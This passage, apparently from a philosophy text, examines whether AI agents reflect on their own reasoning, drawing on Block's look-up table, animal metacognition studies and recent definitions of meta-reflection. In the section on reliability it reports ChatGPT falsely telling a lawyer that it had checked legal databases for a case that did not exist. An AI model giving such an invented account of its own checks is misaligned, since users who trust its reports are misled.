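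Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who record every such conversation in which the second party's replies are sensible. When a user types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

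If a user asked for a proof, this machine could write 20 failed inductions, remark that induction seems hopeless and change to a proof by contradiction. The argument about reflection is then as follows:

1. The machine could give every reply that a reflective agent might give in an hour.
2. It never assesses a proof, because all it does is match the conversation so far against its list.
3. So even complete knowledge of how a system would reply cannot establish that it assesses its own reasoning.

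The obvious objection is the size of the list. Block supposes, for the sake of illustration, that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour-long test might use 100 sentences, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since the target is a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity to reply sensibly. It has less force as a reason to doubt a real agent, which has limited memory and must produce proofs that nobody has stored. Good performance on enough new problems is evidence against a look-up table, although it does not rule out imitation or a first-order process.

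Someone could amend the definition to exclude systems whose memory or computation grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that doing so concedes the main point, because the amendment sets a condition on internal processing. He also describes a machine that might satisfy the amended definition. It works out what a person would type by calculating the movements of every particle in her body, solving the same equations over and over.

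Block thinks that this second machine is arguably not intelligent either. The example is less persuasive when applied to reflection. A complete simulation of a mathematician would include states that track how her proof is going and cause her to change method. On a functionalist view, those states are monitoring. The look-up table has no such states while it is answering, and their absence is a better reason than its strange design to deny that it monitors anything.

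This gives little support to the architectural explanation. Block imagines meeting Martians who behave just as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He rules out one way of producing behaviour as intelligent, but he doesn't require any particular alternative.

The look-up table would, however, have reflective capacity as defined here, since its assessments would be related to the quality of the proofs and its replies would change accordingly. The definition identifies the behaviour to be explained, and here the explanation would be the programmers' foresight. In Block's more practical example, a chess player plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability. GPT-3.5 received similar help when a program with access to the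 answers stopped it as soon as it was right.

### First-order explanations

Researchers who study animals face a similar problem, because a monkey cannot describe its reasons. In a typical experiment, a monkey judges which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward for a right answer and has to wait after a wrong one, but it can also skip the trial. Macaques skip more often when the lines are hard to tell apart, and many psychologists have concluded that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty.

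Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, reject this conclusion:

1. Skipping a trial is evidence of metacognition only if it requires the animal to represent its own uncertainty.
2. An animal could skip adaptively just by predicting what each action will lead to and avoiding the risky ones.
3. So skipping hard trials is not good evidence of metacognition.

A simple calculation shows how the second premise works. Suppose a reward is worth 1, the wait costs 0.5 and skipping is worth nothing. An animal with a chance $p$ of being right can expect

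$$p - 0.5(1-p)$$

from answering, which is positive whenever $p$ is above one third. A pure guess between two options is worth 0.25, so the animal should guess. A pure guess among six is worth −0.25, so it should skip. Capuchin monkeys behaved much like this. They made little use of the skip option when there were two possible answers, but began to use it adaptively when a later experiment gave them six.

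Carruthers's *Two Concepts of Metacognition* distinguishes executive processes, which monitor and control other processes, from metarepresentational processes, which represent them. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not usually called metacognition. The objection that metacognition collapses into architecture is more persuasive against the executive sense, because a process's place in a hierarchy of control is part of how the system is organised. That hierarchy does not determine whether one state represents another.

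Carruthers and Williams require the animal to represent its own mental states, but not to have a concept of uncertainty. Someone who sees a shadowy shape in a forest can think "that might be dangerous" about a bear without recognising it as a bear, and an animal might represent its own mental states in a similarly limited way. Proust (2019) resists even the requirement that the animal represent its mental states, suggesting that the Greek prefix "meta" tempts people to read metacognition as second-order representation.

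Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is Prior*, had already replied to an earlier version of the argument. Carruthers had proposed a gatekeeper to explain some of the data. This mechanism holds an animal back when two plans are almost equally strong and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues answer that a process that evaluates the outputs of first-order cognition and changes the animal's strategy is what psychologists mean by metacognition. Carruthers can accept that description and still call the gatekeeper executive, so this part of the dispute is mostly about the word "metacognition".

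The reply also cites an experiment in which monkeys used the uncertainty response sensibly even though the researchers had removed the link between that response and particular rewards or stimuli. This is strong evidence against a learned habit of skipping certain pictures, but weaker evidence against risk appraisal, because an animal could still predict from what it sees that a choice is likely to fail. Couchman and colleagues also cited the capuchins' failure to skip, arguing that animals so good at first-order tasks should have learned to skip if skipping were first-order. The later success with six options weakens that argument.

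In a study that Carruthers and Williams describe, Nicholson and colleagues tested the first-order account in people. Autistic and non-autistic adults did a task modelled on the monkeys' and also rated their confidence in words. If both tasks draw on the same metacognitive ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation was almost zero in both groups. Autistic participants did as well as the others at skipping but worse at judging their confidence, the pattern Carruthers had predicted. Carruthers and Williams admit that people might have two separate metacognitive abilities. A near-zero correlation can also arise when a task measures individual differences poorly. Even so, the results make it harder to treat success at skipping as a simple form of the ability people use to report their confidence.

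The agent that drops induction may be in the monkey's position. After 20 failures, it could predict that a 21st attempt will fail and that proof by contradiction is more promising, without representing anything about itself. It would still have reflective capacity, but would not meet Singh and colleagues' two conditions for introspection. One useful test is to ask the agent how a stronger prover should proceed. The agent should advise against induction if it has concluded only that induction does not suit the theorem, but might still recommend it if it represents its own limits.

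### Defining reflection by function or by design

Some recent proposals define reflection without first settling what an agent represents. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defines meta-reflection as the ability to keep performing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change, by switching strategy where necessary. A limit can be any material fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as its number of layers or the text in its context window.

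By this standard, one change of strategy is not enough. An experimenter would have to vary the agent's limits, for instance by halving the number of tokens it can use. If induction no longer fits the budget, the agent should drop it sooner. With ten times the budget, it should be willing to try a longer induction that didn't fit before. Steady performance counts only if the change made the task harder, so coping with a different font would not count.

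Fleig-Goldstein treats the ability as a matter of degree. One agent is more strongly committed to a goal than another if it succeeds in every condition where the other succeeds and in some where the other fails. Many pairs of agents therefore can't be ranked, such as one that fails only when short of memory and another that fails only when given false hints.

These tests can distinguish Block's machine from an agent that adapts. Telling the machine that it has less time would not reveal the difference, because the programmers could have anticipated that sentence. But deleting half its recordings would leave gaps, and the machine has no way to find another strategy. The standard is harder to apply to original mathematics. Nobody knows the best way to use 50,000 tokens on an unsolved problem, so experimenters would usually have to compare the agent with similar systems.

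The definition also covers some unlikely cases. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a stream that finds a new route around a rock could count as weakly meta-reflective, because it adapts to an obstacle. So could a smart toaster that orders more bread when it runs out. This breadth is reasonable in a definition of adaptive behaviour, but it means that meta-reflection alone is not evidence of monitoring. Fleig-Goldstein leaves the mechanism open and suggests that larger models, written reasoning or a component that tracks the success of several strategies might help.

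Selzer (2026), in *When Does a Machine Become a Self-Conscious Agent?*, sets a much higher threshold, called Endogenous Reflective Agency. It has five criteria, all of them necessary:

- The agent starts inquiries of its own.
- It has a lasting model of itself that it can revise.
- It generates its own values.
- It can reflect on its reflections, within limits.
- Its internal activity and its surroundings influence each other.

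Selzer's Silence Test removes outside prompts and rewards and checks whether the agent still directs its own activity and revises itself in light of its history. The agent would not pass just by giving up on induction in the middle of an assigned problem. It would come closer if, with no new task, it asked why it had spent 20 attempts on induction and changed how it chooses methods. The test depends heavily on what counts as a prompt, since a scaffold can wake an agent every hour and tell it to review its notes.

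Selzer's criteria explicitly constrain a system's cognitive architecture but not its substrate, the material it runs on. The same program could meet them on silicon or another material, while an agent with no lasting self-model would fail on either. Evidence that reflection does not depend on neurons is therefore not evidence that it is independent of architecture.

*Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) argues that a reflective agent first needs an architecture that separates reflection from decision-making and action. It proposes adding a reflective layer to a standard learning agent, with four tiers of ability. An agent in the first tier has models of itself and others, predicts what would happen if it took an action, and can block that action. The second tier adds the ability to learn new models, the third to propose several different courses of action, and the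 fourth to express existing models in new forms.

In this design, one of eight information flows lets the reflective layer examine the agent's progress and check whether it is stuck. After repeated failures, the proof agent would use that flow, then draw on the third tier to propose a proof by contradiction or some other approach. In the fourth tier, it might restate a problem about numbers as one about shapes. An agent that switched to contradiction at the same moment, but because a long run of failures made the word "contradiction" more probable, would have no such layer.

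Lewis and Sarkadi say that feed-forward networks have no inherent capacity for reflection because they process information at a single level. They argue for a separate layer, but the evidence they cite is that self-monitoring is easier to build this way, which does not make the layer necessary. They also accept that such cognitive processes might emerge in a complex system without being explicitly designed. Llama has since learned to verify and backtrack without a new module. Their proposal is more convincing as a way to build reflective agents than as a definition of reflection.

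### Whether reflection makes an agent more reliable

If reflection seldom improves reasoning, it might explain very little about good reasoning. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, responds to Hilary Kornblith, who holds that second-order mental states are not very different from first-order ones and that reflection is "almost useless" for making people more reliable. According to Kornblith, people who examine a belief usually become more confident in it, and often invent reasons that played no part in producing it. A reflective prover might similarly study its failed inductions and conclude that induction was the right method.

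Nagel finds this pattern in language models. In 2023 a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had cited was real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found the case in legal databases. The case did not exist, and the model had no access to those databases.

Nagel also gave GPT-4 a problem about ordering pizzas for a school tournament. When it worked step by step, it reached the right answer, 39, and its explanation matched the steps it had written. When Nagel made it answer in one sentence, its answer was 61. When Nagel asked it to explain 61, it calculated 41, identified a mistake, made another and finished with 64. These are single conversations with an old model, but they illustrate Nagel's point that agents reflect worst when they most need to.

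Larger experiments partly support Kornblith's view. Most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues studied only confirmed the previous answer, but reflection also corrected too many errors to be called useless. Kornblith's view is compatible with both explanations of reflective capacity. A reflection that endorses good and bad answers alike does not assess them, so it does not meet the definition, whatever architecture produces it.

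Nagel's main reply is that people reflect mostly with other people. Someone who spells out the reasons for a belief may only become more sure of it, but listeners can then find the faulty step in the reasoning. Nagel cites experiments in which small groups did far better than individuals on a logic puzzle, even when members began by arguing over two wrong answers.

On this view, an agent that cannot see why its induction keeps failing should write out the attempt for another agent to read. Another agent found Claude's mistake in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem this way. That agent needed only the written work, not access to Claude's internal states, and Claude still had to judge whether the objection was right.
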